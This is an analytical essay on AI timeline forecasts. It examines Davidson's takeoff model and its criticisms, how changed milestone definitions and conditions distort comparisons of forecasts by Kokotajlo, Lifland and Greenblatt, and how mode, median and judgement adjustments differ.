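That example depends heavily on the assumption of no diminishing returns. Suppose instead that AI multiplies research input by ten, that input otherwise keeps growing as before, and that r is 1.25. Progress is ten times faster at first. But the larger input soon makes up most of the cumulative research, so each further doubling takes much more work, and growth falls back towards its old rate. Efficiency ends up about 18 times (10^1.25) what it would have been without the tenfold increase, and that ratio then stays constant.

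| Years to cover the last four orders of magnitude | 3.6-fold growth, algorithms 1.3-fold | 10.7-fold growth, algorithms 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Algorithmic progress ten times faster throughout | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Ten times the research input, with diminishing returns | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Diminishing returns cut the saving from 4.7 years to 1.9 in the slower version, and from 3.1 to 1.2 in the faster one. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI's contribution keeps rising instead of jumping once, so the acceleration lasts longer, but diminishing returns, modeled with the same equation, still reduce it.

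Some of Davidson's additions lengthened his estimate. In a simple calculation with rising investment and no help from AI, going from 20% to 100% automation took about eight years. Treating investment more carefully and adding further bottlenecks raised that to about twelve, so a more detailed model that stopped there would have given a later date. The time fell to about five years only when he let AI automate research and production.

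Funding for chip research has grown more slowly in recent decades, so the semi-endogenous equation implies that progress in computation per dollar keeps slowing during the 2020s, until investment picks up. Cotra's trend does not include this slowdown.

Experiments may be an even tighter constraint. Researchers test ideas about algorithms by training models, which takes chips. In the Full Takeoff Model, a fixed share of software research depends on physical compute, and adding AI researchers can't replace that share. If experiments had half the weight in a simple formula like the first one above, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would produce ten times as much research. Davidson guesses that the constraint on hardware research is looser. He thinks unlimited AI labour with no new equipment might speed up hardware research about a hundredfold, while raising world output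 only about sixfold.

### More parameters, with less evidence

Each of these mechanisms needs numbers that Biological Anchors did not need. The Full Takeoff Model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its investment estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To estimate how fast the world could expand chip production, for example, Davidson looked at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a factory. He averaged the resulting ranges and got 22% a year.

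Adding a real mechanism can make a forecast less reliable if nobody can measure the mechanism's strength. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is already hard to estimate from data. A modeller who replaces it with research input and r still needs that uncertain growth rate, plus a measure of research effort that may be just as uncertain. But the modeller can then examine what happens when research effort changes, which isn't possible with a trend alone.

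The old parameters still affect the median date. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, a shift nearly as large as the difference between his model and Biological Anchors.

### Criticisms of Davidson's model

One critic read the model's code and found that it calculates the compute needed for each level of automation from the requirement for 100% and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%, extending the same spacing to easier tasks. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, but keeps the same estimate for the easiest 20%. The requirement for 100% rises from 10^36 to 10^39, and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The compute needed to automate 5% of tasks then falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and the surge in investment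 comes about two and a half years earlier.

Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, we should expect them to bunch together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't help someone whose new evidence is only about the hardest tasks. The critic's alternative code kept the easy tasks where they were. In a test case where a clever trick takes AI straight from 20% to 100%, the alternative code brought the date forward by 3.4 years, while the original brought it forward by a little over one year. The flaw can be fixed in a few lines, but most people who quote the model's dates will never have looked at that part of the code.

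The same critic objected to a general lesson that Davidson drew from the model, that for a fixed final requirement, a slower transition from 20% to 100% means an earlier arrival. This is true when only the gap changes. But whatever makes the transition slow in reality, such as trouble fitting AI into workplaces, might also make human labour harder to replace in research. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, strengthened the research bottleneck and removed the option of substituting thinking time for training, the date moved later. Davidson's simulations include correlations, but the ones he singles out as most important link the requirement, the gap and the growth of investment, not the bottleneck.

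New kinds of work complicate the milestone, because AI may automate every task that existed in 2020 and still leave people doing jobs that nobody had thought of then. Davidson suggests strengthening the bottleneck parameter and counting the new tasks in the requirement. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when AI arrives, since a later date leaves more time for new tasks to appear, so the model would need its own answer as an input. This objection is stronger for dates in the 2060s than for dates ten years away.

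Economists might question the growth theory, which has limited empirical support. Davidson replies that he knows of no better way to forecast research progress, and that the theory explains part of the historical slowdown in hardware. He concedes that the lack of any model of companies' incentives to invest is a significant weakness. Epoch was then working on a model to address it. GATE's planner is one answer, but a planner who maximises everyone's consumption does not closely resemble competing AI companies.

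The deepest disagreement is about whether effective compute is the right thing to model. Researchers who expect a new approach to AI to overtake present methods think that modeling a steady rise in the percentage of tasks automated leaves out the most important change. Davidson didn't find the specific arguments for a sudden jump convincing, but he gave about a 6% chance to a jump around the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. His model also leaves out data, the time needed to deploy AI, and the time displaced researchers need to find new work. After considering these omissions, he expected the move from 20% to 100% automation to take about 30% longer than in his simulations, but he also thought it more likely than in the simulations to take less than a year.

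## Changed milestones

When Davidson added mechanisms to Cotra's model, he also chose a harder milestone, which raised the requirement tenfold. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that increase alone delays the toy model's date by 1.8 years, so his other changes moved the median earlier by somewhat more than the ten years between the two models' medians.

Davidson explained his change of target. Other changes are harder to notice, because the milestone's name stays the same or because readers treat forecasts of different events as one series.

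### What the milestones mean

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the vaguest of the common milestone names, and roughly means AI that can do almost everything. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced it with narrower terms, although its charts of past forecasts still use "AGI" for top-expert-dominating AI. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, defines a weak and a strong version of AGI, each by a list of tests.

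| Milestone | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI with "at least as big of an impact as the Industrial Revolution" | AI Futures Project, on Cotra's report |
| High-level machine intelligence | "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Epoch AI, on a forecasting survey |
| Full automation of labour | "all human occupations becoming fully automatable" | AI Futures Project, on the 2023 survey of AI researchers |
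| Superhuman coder | An AI as productive as a leading company's coders would be if all were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each | AI Futures Project |
| Automated Coder | AI for which a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can fully automate AI research, "making all human researchers obsolete" | AI Futures Project |
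| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | AI Futures Project |
| Superintelligence | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Weakly general AI | One system that passes a basic Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, does well in school mathematics and learns a hard Atari game | Metaculus |
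| General AI (strong version) | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and scores highly on wide-ranging exam questions and programming problems | Metaculus |

Some of these milestones imply others. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans, so it also counts as top-expert-dominating AI, which only has to match them. A superhuman coder also counts as an Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. A superhuman AI researcher is an Automated Coder by definition.

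Reaching one milestone may also not mean reaching another because their requirements for speed, computing power or physical work differ. Top-expert-dominating AI could write code as well as anyone and still not be a superhuman coder, if it worked at human speed. If it needed too much computing power, it might not even be an Automated Coder, which can use only 5% of the company's computing power. Top-expert-dominating AI also doesn't need to handle physical objects. High-level machine intelligence apparently does, and so does Metaculus's strong version, which must be able to assemble a model car.

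Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because its definition concerns effects on the world. Machines could become able to do every task and then go largely unused for years, or a collection of specialised systems could transform the economy with no general one among them. (Cotra herself later lowered her bar for it.)

A milestone can also keep its name while its definition changes. In the AI 2027 forecast of April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to match a company's best researchers as if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the best researchers. Forecasters can also define the same term differently. In her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used "top-human-expert dominating AI" for a system better than the world's leading expert in any domain, at comparable time and cost. Under the AI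 Futures Project's definition, the system only has to equal top experts, and only at virtually all tasks.

### How to measure a redefinition

Suppose a forecaster's old median was for milestone M₁ and the new one is for M₂. Write T_old and T_new for the medians the forecaster held at the two times. The apparent change then splits into two parts:

$$T_{new}(M_2) - T_{old}(M_1) = \underbrace{T_{new}(M_1) - T_{old}(M_1)}_{\text{change of view}} + \underbrace{T_{new}(M_2) - T_{new}(M_1)}_{\text{redefinition}}$$

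The last term compares two milestones in one forecast on one date. The evidence, model and forecaster are the same for both, so the whole gap comes from how the milestones are defined.

Eli Lifland's forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) are an example. In April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, which the group plots as the middle of the year. Around New Year 2026 his median was mid 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI. His view of AGI had moved three and a half years later, but someone who compared the old AGI date with the new Automated Coder date would see a move of only one year, because the Automated Coder is an easier milestone.

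The same kind of subtraction is possible for several of the group's forecasts. The table's April 2026 dates for top-expert-dominating AI come from the AI Futures Project's statement that both men's medians had moved up by about a year and a half.

| Forecast | Coding milestone | Top-expert-dominating AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | December 2030 | About 1 year |
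| Lifland, December 2025–January 2026 | Mid 2032 (Automated Coder) | January 2035 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid 2028 (Automated Coder) | About mid 2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid 2030 (Automated Coder) | About mid 2033 | About 3 years |

Lifland's gap probably didn't grow between the last two forecasts. The April update gives his previous Automated Coder median as early 2032 rather than mid 2032, so the earlier gap would also have been nearly three years.

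Changing the milestone from top-expert-dominating AI to the Automated Coder therefore brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about one year and Lifland's by two and a half or three. They agree on the definitions but disagree about how fast AI improves once it can do all the coding. Much of that disagreement concerns research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Kokotajlo's median for how quickly AI's research taste improves was 3.0 on the model's scale, and Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

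The gap between milestones also depends on whether it comes from a model or from the forecaster's final judgement. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's median with his inputs. His median for top-expert-dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model omits the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The model's gap between the two milestones was about five and a half years, more than twice his own.

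Switching from superhuman coder to Automated Coder changed the forecast less, making it about a year earlier. With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. It gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, but that date comes from setting every input to its median rather than from the median of the model's results, so the one-year difference is only approximate.

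The gap between two milestones' medians measures how far a redefinition moves a published date, but it isn't a forecast of how long the step between the milestones will take. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios: the first milestone arrives in 2028 and the second in 2033, the first in 2031 and the second in 2032, or the first in 2040 and the second in 2045. The medians are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, although the wait is five years in two of the three scenarios.

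Milestones can also be compared by their probabilities for a fixed date. Cotra put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, where "nearly full" means that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave 5% to her version of top-expert-dominating AI and 2.5% to self-sufficient AI, which could maintain its own hardware and keep growing if all humans died. These probabilities don't show how many years separate the milestones, but they show that she thought a company could automate its research by the end of 2026 and still not have the more capable systems.

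### The toy model again

In the toy model, redefining a milestone to need two orders of magnitude less effective compute moves its forecast date 2/g years earlier. That is 3.6 years at the 2020 growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 1.9 years at the new rate of 10.7-fold.

Research feedback shrinks the difference further. If AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster over that stretch, with no diminishing returns, the two orders of magnitude take about 1.3 years in the slower version and 0.4 years in the faster one. The choice of advanced milestone therefore matters less to forecasters who expect strong feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence, because developers could use it to build better AI. The exact milestone matters more to forecasters who expect research to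 run short of chips for experiments.

### What surveys of researchers show

The largest gap between two wordings is 69 years, in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would adopt them.

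The two dates seem inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents gave it a later date. They may have pictured something different when they read "occupation", such as a surgeon or a salesperson with the social expectations attached to the job. They may also not have compared the two.

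The answers also depended on the form of the question. Some versions asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others asked for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The AI Futures Project describes the resulting differences as huge. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, they are much weaker evidence about the time between two events than Lifland's gap of two and a half years.

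Grace and her colleagues had also asked both questions in 2022, when the medians were 2060 and 2164. A year later, the first median was 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Redefinition can't explain these shifts, because the wording of the questions stayed the same.

Those two changes differ greatly in years, but each shortened the wait by a little over a third. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labour fell from 142 to 93. In the toy model, faster growth shortens every wait by the same proportion. Two questions aren't enough to establish that respondents reasoned this way, and the 2023 survey also drew on a wider range of venues than the 2022 one. Still, the pattern fits a general increase in the expected pace of AI better than a change in what people thought either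 milestone required.

A more recent survey covers the same milestone but sampled different people, so its results don't extend the series. Epoch AI analysed the survey, in which the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The AI Digest recruited mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and most of the respondents with experience in AI had five years of it or less. The 17-year difference between this survey's 2030 and the researcher survey's 2047 could come largely from who answered. To show a change of view, a new wave of the researcher survey would have to sample the same kind of people as before.

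### Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo has published more forecasts with dates than almost anyone in the field. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project charted them as his AGI medians, although the underlying forecasts are for several different events. The last row below adds the April 2026 update.

| Date of forecast | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070, inferred | Human-machine intelligence parity |
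| Early 2020 | 2050, inferred | High-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Point of no return |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | "AI timelines" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | "Timelines" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable |
| February 2024 and January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
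| November 2025 | About 2030 | "Timelines" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI |
| April 2026 | About mid 2029 | Top-expert-dominating AI |

Kokotajlo's median appears to have fallen by forty years between 2018 and November 2020, but the early part of that fall is the least certain because he didn't state a median in 2018 or early 2020. He gave a 30% chance by 2040, then raised it to 40%, and the group roughly estimated medians from those numbers. Other reasonable assumptions give different medians. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year, the 2018 median would be about 2061 and the early 2020 one about 2047, a fall of 14 years rather than the group's 20. The group also warns that the 2018 question could resolve before top-expert-dominating AI exists, although Kokotajlo read it at the time as meaning something similar.

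The next drop, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, coincides with a change in the event being forecast. The 2030 median is for the point of no return, which Mowshowitz describes as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. That could happen before AI matches top experts, if people had already lost the ability to change course, or well after, if they kept control of very capable systems. A 2030 median for the point of no return therefore doesn't determine a median for AGI.

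Even so, most of this drop is probably real. By August 2021, Kokotajlo's median for "AI timelines" was 2029. The phrase is vague, but he is unlikely to have used it for something he expected decades before AGI. Unless his views changed dramatically in the nine months between the two forecasts, his AGI median in November 2020 was probably in the early 2030s. The redefinition might account for a few of the twenty years.

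From the end of 2022, the labels matter less. His median stayed at 2027 for two years while the event he was forecasting changed from unspecified "timelines" to the automation of 99% of remote jobs and then to AGI. The remote-jobs milestone is close to the group's current test for top-expert-dominating AI, which requires AI that could automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Given his views about how fast AI would be improving by then, one event might come somewhat before the other, but not years before.

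A change of milestone also doesn't explain the later movement, from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then back to about mid 2029. The entries for January 2025, February 2025 and August 2025 all concern AGI, and the last two in the table share a precise definition. Press reports made the lengthening look larger or smaller by comparing his most likely year with a later median, which is a separate mistake. Differences of a few months mean little, because the group places a forecast of "2030" in the middle of the year for lack of a more precise date.

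The broad pattern is therefore reliable: medians fell a lot before 2023, levelled off, lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026. But the size of the early fall is unreliable, as is any growth rate calculated from it.

Lifland's median was 2041 for Metaculus's weakly general AI in 2020 and about 2060 for transformative AI in 2021. Treating these as forecasts of the same milestone would make his timeline appear to lengthen by about 19 years in a single year. The group instead lists his 2020 AGI median as unknown and notes that it was probably later than 2041.

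### A redefinition that hides progress

The AI Futures Project changed its focus again in 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) focused on the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median for it was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on the superhuman AI researcher, which all the forecasters said would probably arrive in 2027.

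A change to a harder milestone hid nearly all of the movement in Kokotajlo's forecast between August and November. His headline date in August was November 2027, for the Automated Coder, and in November it was 2027, for the superhuman AI researcher. In August he had put his median for the superhuman AI researcher at about the end of 2028, so his date for that milestone moved at least a year earlier in under three months.

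The November forecast also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, depending on the author. Even for this milestone, the most confident author's median now falls in 2027. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, but both sides of this disagreement define the event in much the same way.

The update's claim that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all" suggests a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario. The lower bar for a superhuman AI researcher complicates that comparison, because an AI that only matches a company's best researchers could arrive in 2027 even if one that meets the scenario's original definition does not. The main quantitative comparison avoids this problem. In it, the group estimates that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, and that this acceleration is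 five months ahead of the scenario.

In August, the AI Futures Project kept every milestone's name and definition but decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns from, for example, government intervention. Its documentation had previously implied that the authors allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The new assumption also redefines the milestones, because "the Automated Coder arrives" and "the Automated Coder arrives if nobody deliberately slows down" are different events. Leaving out slowdowns can only make a date earlier or leave it unchanged. Since the authors hadn't been consistent before, nobody can say exactly how much the new assumption changed each author's dates.

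### Whether to redefine at all

One good reason to change a milestone is that it is too vague to test. If nobody has agreed on what AGI is, almost no outcome can prove a forecast of "AGI by 2030" wrong. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all and tries to restate its prediction of "powerful AI" so that events could prove it true or false. The post also asks for intermediate predictions, which would let people check the forecast before its final date.

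Nearer milestones can also be easier to model. The AI Futures Model calculates the path to full coding automation in some detail, but the group describes the model's translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so it makes sense to publish a date for the event the model handles best. A date for automated research may also be more useful to a government or company than a date for AI that can do everything, because there could be little time left to act after research is automated.

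Each change of milestone breaks the series of forecasts, making it harder to check whether a forecaster has been consistently too early or too late. A move to an easier target can also look like faster progress. This can happen unintentionally, because forecasters naturally become more interested in coding when AI gets good at it. The milestones most likely to attract attention are therefore those that AI is already approaching.

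A forecaster who switches milestones can keep most of the benefits and avoid many of the drawbacks by giving dates for both the old and new milestones at the time of the switch. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it made the Automated Coder its headline milestone but still reported the new model's dates for the superhuman coder. Such a comparison can go out of date, because the gap between milestones is itself a forecast. In April 2025, Lifland put top-expert-dominating AI one year after his coding milestone. By the following January he put it two and a half years after, so anyone still subtracting one year from his date for top-expert-dominating AI to get his coding date would have been off by eighteen months.

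## Movement that comes from none of the three

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but gave different new dates. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) reported that his forecast for autonomous AI coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. A day later, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030 for the whole scenario. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) gave 2034 for superintelligence and said Kokotajlo had originally predicted the end of the world for April 2027.

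Kokotajlo's AGI median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, about two and a half years. But the articles measured the change from 2027, which wasn't his median when AI 2027 came out, and some also used an end date that wasn't his. The AI Futures Project published a correction on January 27.

Some readers mistook the scenario's year for a confident prediction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described its scenario as one of many possible futures. In November 2025, six weeks before the Guardian article, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

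Several articles then compared that most likely year with a different kind of number, either a new median or the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. Some also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, because the model's website opened on a forecast that used Lifland's parameters. The site did identify the parameters as Lifland's, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default. The 2034 date probably came from the Lifland forecast too, since it is years too late to fit Kokotajlo's other forecasts.

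The group shares some of the blame with the journalists, since it admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year prominently. A reader who had followed the project closely made the same comparison in a comment on the AI Futures Project's December post, calling the move "from 2027 to 2031" a drastic slowdown that had lost the forecasters some trust.

The choice of 2027 was partly an accident of drafting. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors later said online that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the draft was nearly finished by the time he changed it to 2028. A critic thought it disingenuous to publish a scenario set earlier than its authors' medians. The co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the authors are open about it. That standard seems reasonable, but few readers will look up the percentiles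 when the year is in the title.

### Mode, median and median-parameter output

The mode, or modal year, is the year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive. It can differ from the median. Both can differ from the median-parameter output, which is the date the model produces when run once with every input set to its own median.

A small example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a model has two independent inputs. One is the date AI would reach the milestone if nothing got in the way, with a 40% chance of 2027, 30% of 2029 and 30% of 2031. The other is a shortage of training data, which has a 40% chance of adding six years and otherwise adds nothing. Multiplying the chances gives this distribution:

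| Arrival | Data shortage? | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 24% | 24% |
| 2029 | No | 18% | 42% |
| 2031 | No | 18% | 60% |
| 2033 | Yes | 16% | 76% |
| 2035 | Yes | 12% | 88% |
| 2037 | Yes | 12% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, although there is a 76% chance that the milestone arrives later. The median is 2031. The median-parameter output, which sets each input to its median, is 2029. The first input's median is 2029, and the second's is no delay, because a shortage is less likely than not. This output therefore leaves out the 40% risk of a shortage, which the median includes.

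A journalist who quoted the mode in April and the median in January would report a four-year delay, even if the forecaster had changed nothing.

The mode can also move in the opposite direction from the median. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update noticed that Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. His median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved earlier, from about mid-2029 to November 2028, and his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%. When two years are nearly tied, a shift that small can change which is more likely, so the modal year is a poor headline number.

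Writing a scenario creates a similar problem. If writers choose the most likely next step each time, the story tends to move faster than they expect real events to, because a step that goes badly can add years while one that goes well can save only a limited amount of time. In the example, choosing the most likely value of each input gives 2027, four years before the median.

### Adjustments on top of a model

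People who build a model don't have to believe its output. Their all-things-considered forecast is the view they hold after adjusting the output by judgment.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and Lifland adjusted it to mid 2032 for his own forecast. If one article quoted the model and a later one quoted Lifland, his forecast would appear to have slipped by a year and a half.

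Lifland chose the later date mainly because he thought the model probably had limitations and mistakes he didn't know about. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when his median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and the old model's was December 2028. By December 2025 he thought his own date looked better than the model's. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress a little. The model leaves this out because it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

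He wanted to adjust the new model less because the group had tested it more thoroughly. The two adjustments are about the same size in years, but the first lengthened the remaining wait by about 40% and the second by about a third, even though the second also had to account for the data problem. He moved his 90th percentile much more, from 2062 to 2085.

Unknown mistakes could make a model too slow as well as too fast. One argument for expecting delay on balance is that if a model puts the milestone five years away, the real date can be at most five years earlier but could be decades later. Lifland's evidence from experience is weaker, because it consists of one earlier forecast, which he judged before anyone knew the outcome. By August 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, earlier than the model output he had thought too early in December. He still gave the same two reasons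 for adjusting the new output to a later date.

Kokotajlo kept the December model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but thought the model was more likely to be right than he was. He ended up with about a 9% chance of a dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also had private information pointing to shorter timelines, and correctly expected that his next update would shorten his own. A forecaster who expects to shorten his timelines already has a reason to do so, so part of Kokotajlo's April revision arguably should have come in December.

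In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead, another of the model's authors, decided that its forecast was too confident. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%. If he later trusted the model more, he could restore the original percentages and move his published forecast earlier without changing any parameters.

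### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecasts the full automation of AI research and development entirely by judgment, without a published timeline model. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of full automation at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered those figures to about 15% and 45%.

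He had thought AI progress in 2025 might be very fast, with time horizons reaching eight hours by the time he wrote. Instead, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without the large jump he had considered possible. He thought full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028. That would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave it about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating the rest of research to take longer.

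The next spring he reversed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability for the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Part of that rise came from using an easier milestone. The 30% is for "parity", the point at which the leading company would lose less by firing everyone working on AI research than by going back to 2020's AI. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. So about 11 percentage points of the rise came from a change of view and 4 from the easier milestone.

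Nobody can divide up the 11 points in the same way. Greenblatt lists several reasons:

- Successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat his expectations.
- AI systems completed software tasks that would take people months or years, when the results were cheap and easy to check.
- He expected a large increase in training compute during 2026.
- He found that better scaffolding, the software that organises an AI's work, helped more than he had thought on very large tasks.

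In a model, some of these reasons would be parameter changes. His conclusion that time horizons on easily checked tasks were already growing superexponentially might be a structural change, if the model had no term for such growth. But he has no equations that would let him remove one reason and see how far the date moves.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, where Greenblatt had given early 2031 as his median for full automation, one reader compared the change in his median with the measured trend. The reader calculated that if the time horizon at 80% success doubled every 125 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2029. That was about six months earlier than Greenblatt had extrapolated in 2025, but his median seemed to have moved two years earlier. By this rough estimate, the trend accounts for a quarter of the change. Greenblatt replied that he also expected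 AI to speed up research more and superexponential growth to begin sooner.

His forecast then moved again, mostly without new evidence. He had first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but after examining his numbers more closely, he decided he was close to Lifland, largely because thinking more carefully had led him to slightly longer timelines. He still publishes exact percentages because he suspects that rounding them would make his forecasts slightly worse. Exact percentages are compatible with unstable views, so a change of a few points needn't reflect any news about AI.

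Readers can also create an apparent shift by treating the gap between two of his medians as the wait between the milestones. His median for parity is early 2031, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI is about three and a half years later. But he puts the median wait between them at only about 1.75 years, assuming that parity arrives before 2035. Adding that wait to early 2031 gives late 2032, almost two years before his actual median for top-expert-dominating AI. Long delays are possible both before and after parity, and together they push the later median out further than the typical wait suggests. His estimate of the wait also excludes cases where parity arrives after 2035, in which he would expect slower progress afterwards.

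### Changed conditions

Greenblatt's dates mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI but include ordinary regulation. He wrote that this might be a mistake. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters have left out all deliberate slowdowns, because they thought a forecast would be more informative without guesses about how likely various slowdowns were.

For example, suppose the six-year delay in the earlier example comes from a government-imposed pause instead of a data shortage. A forecast that assumes no pause drops the three later dates, leaving a 40% chance of 2027, 30% of 2029 and 30% of 2031. The median moves from 2031 to 2029, although the forecaster still thinks a pause has a 40% chance.

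Separating the two questions makes sense if the forecaster knows more about AI than about politics, but people planning for what will actually happen need the 2031 date. The conditional forecast is also harder to check, because if there is a pause, nobody can observe when AI would otherwise have arrived.

### Drift while the milestone hasn't arrived

A median can also move later simply because time passes. In the example with an original median of 2031, if 2027 ends without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 24% chance of arrival in 2027 is gone. That leaves 76%, so the new median is the year by which the remaining chances add up to half of that, or 38%. The chances for 2029 and 2031 add up to only 36%, so the median moves to 2033.

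More generally, let F be the original chance of arrival by a given date. If the milestone hasn't arrived by time t, the new median T′ satisfies

$$F(T') = \frac{1 + F(t)}{2}$$

With F(t) at 24%, the new median is the date that originally had a 62% chance. The two-year jump is so large partly because the example allows arrivals only every other year. With smoother distributions, the drift depends on how much probability the forecaster had given to the time that has passed:

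| Start of year, no arrival yet | Median if each year has a 10% chance | Median if arrival is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid 2032 | 2035 |
| 2030 | Mid 2036 | 2035 |
| 2034 | Mid 2040 | 2037 |

With a constant 10% chance each year, the median stays about six and a half years away, so someone could keep postponing the date for decades without changing their mind. In the other case, the median doesn't move until 2030, and then it moves half a year later for each year that passes.

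Even a well-calibrated forecaster should therefore expect to move the date slightly later in most years, with these delays offset by the chance that the milestone arrives. Uncertainty can grow at the same time. In the AI Futures Project's comments, one of the model's developers said that another year of data should narrow the forecast on average, but might not if timelines lengthened. Compute and the research workforce grow more slowly further into the future, so the remaining probability spreads over more years.

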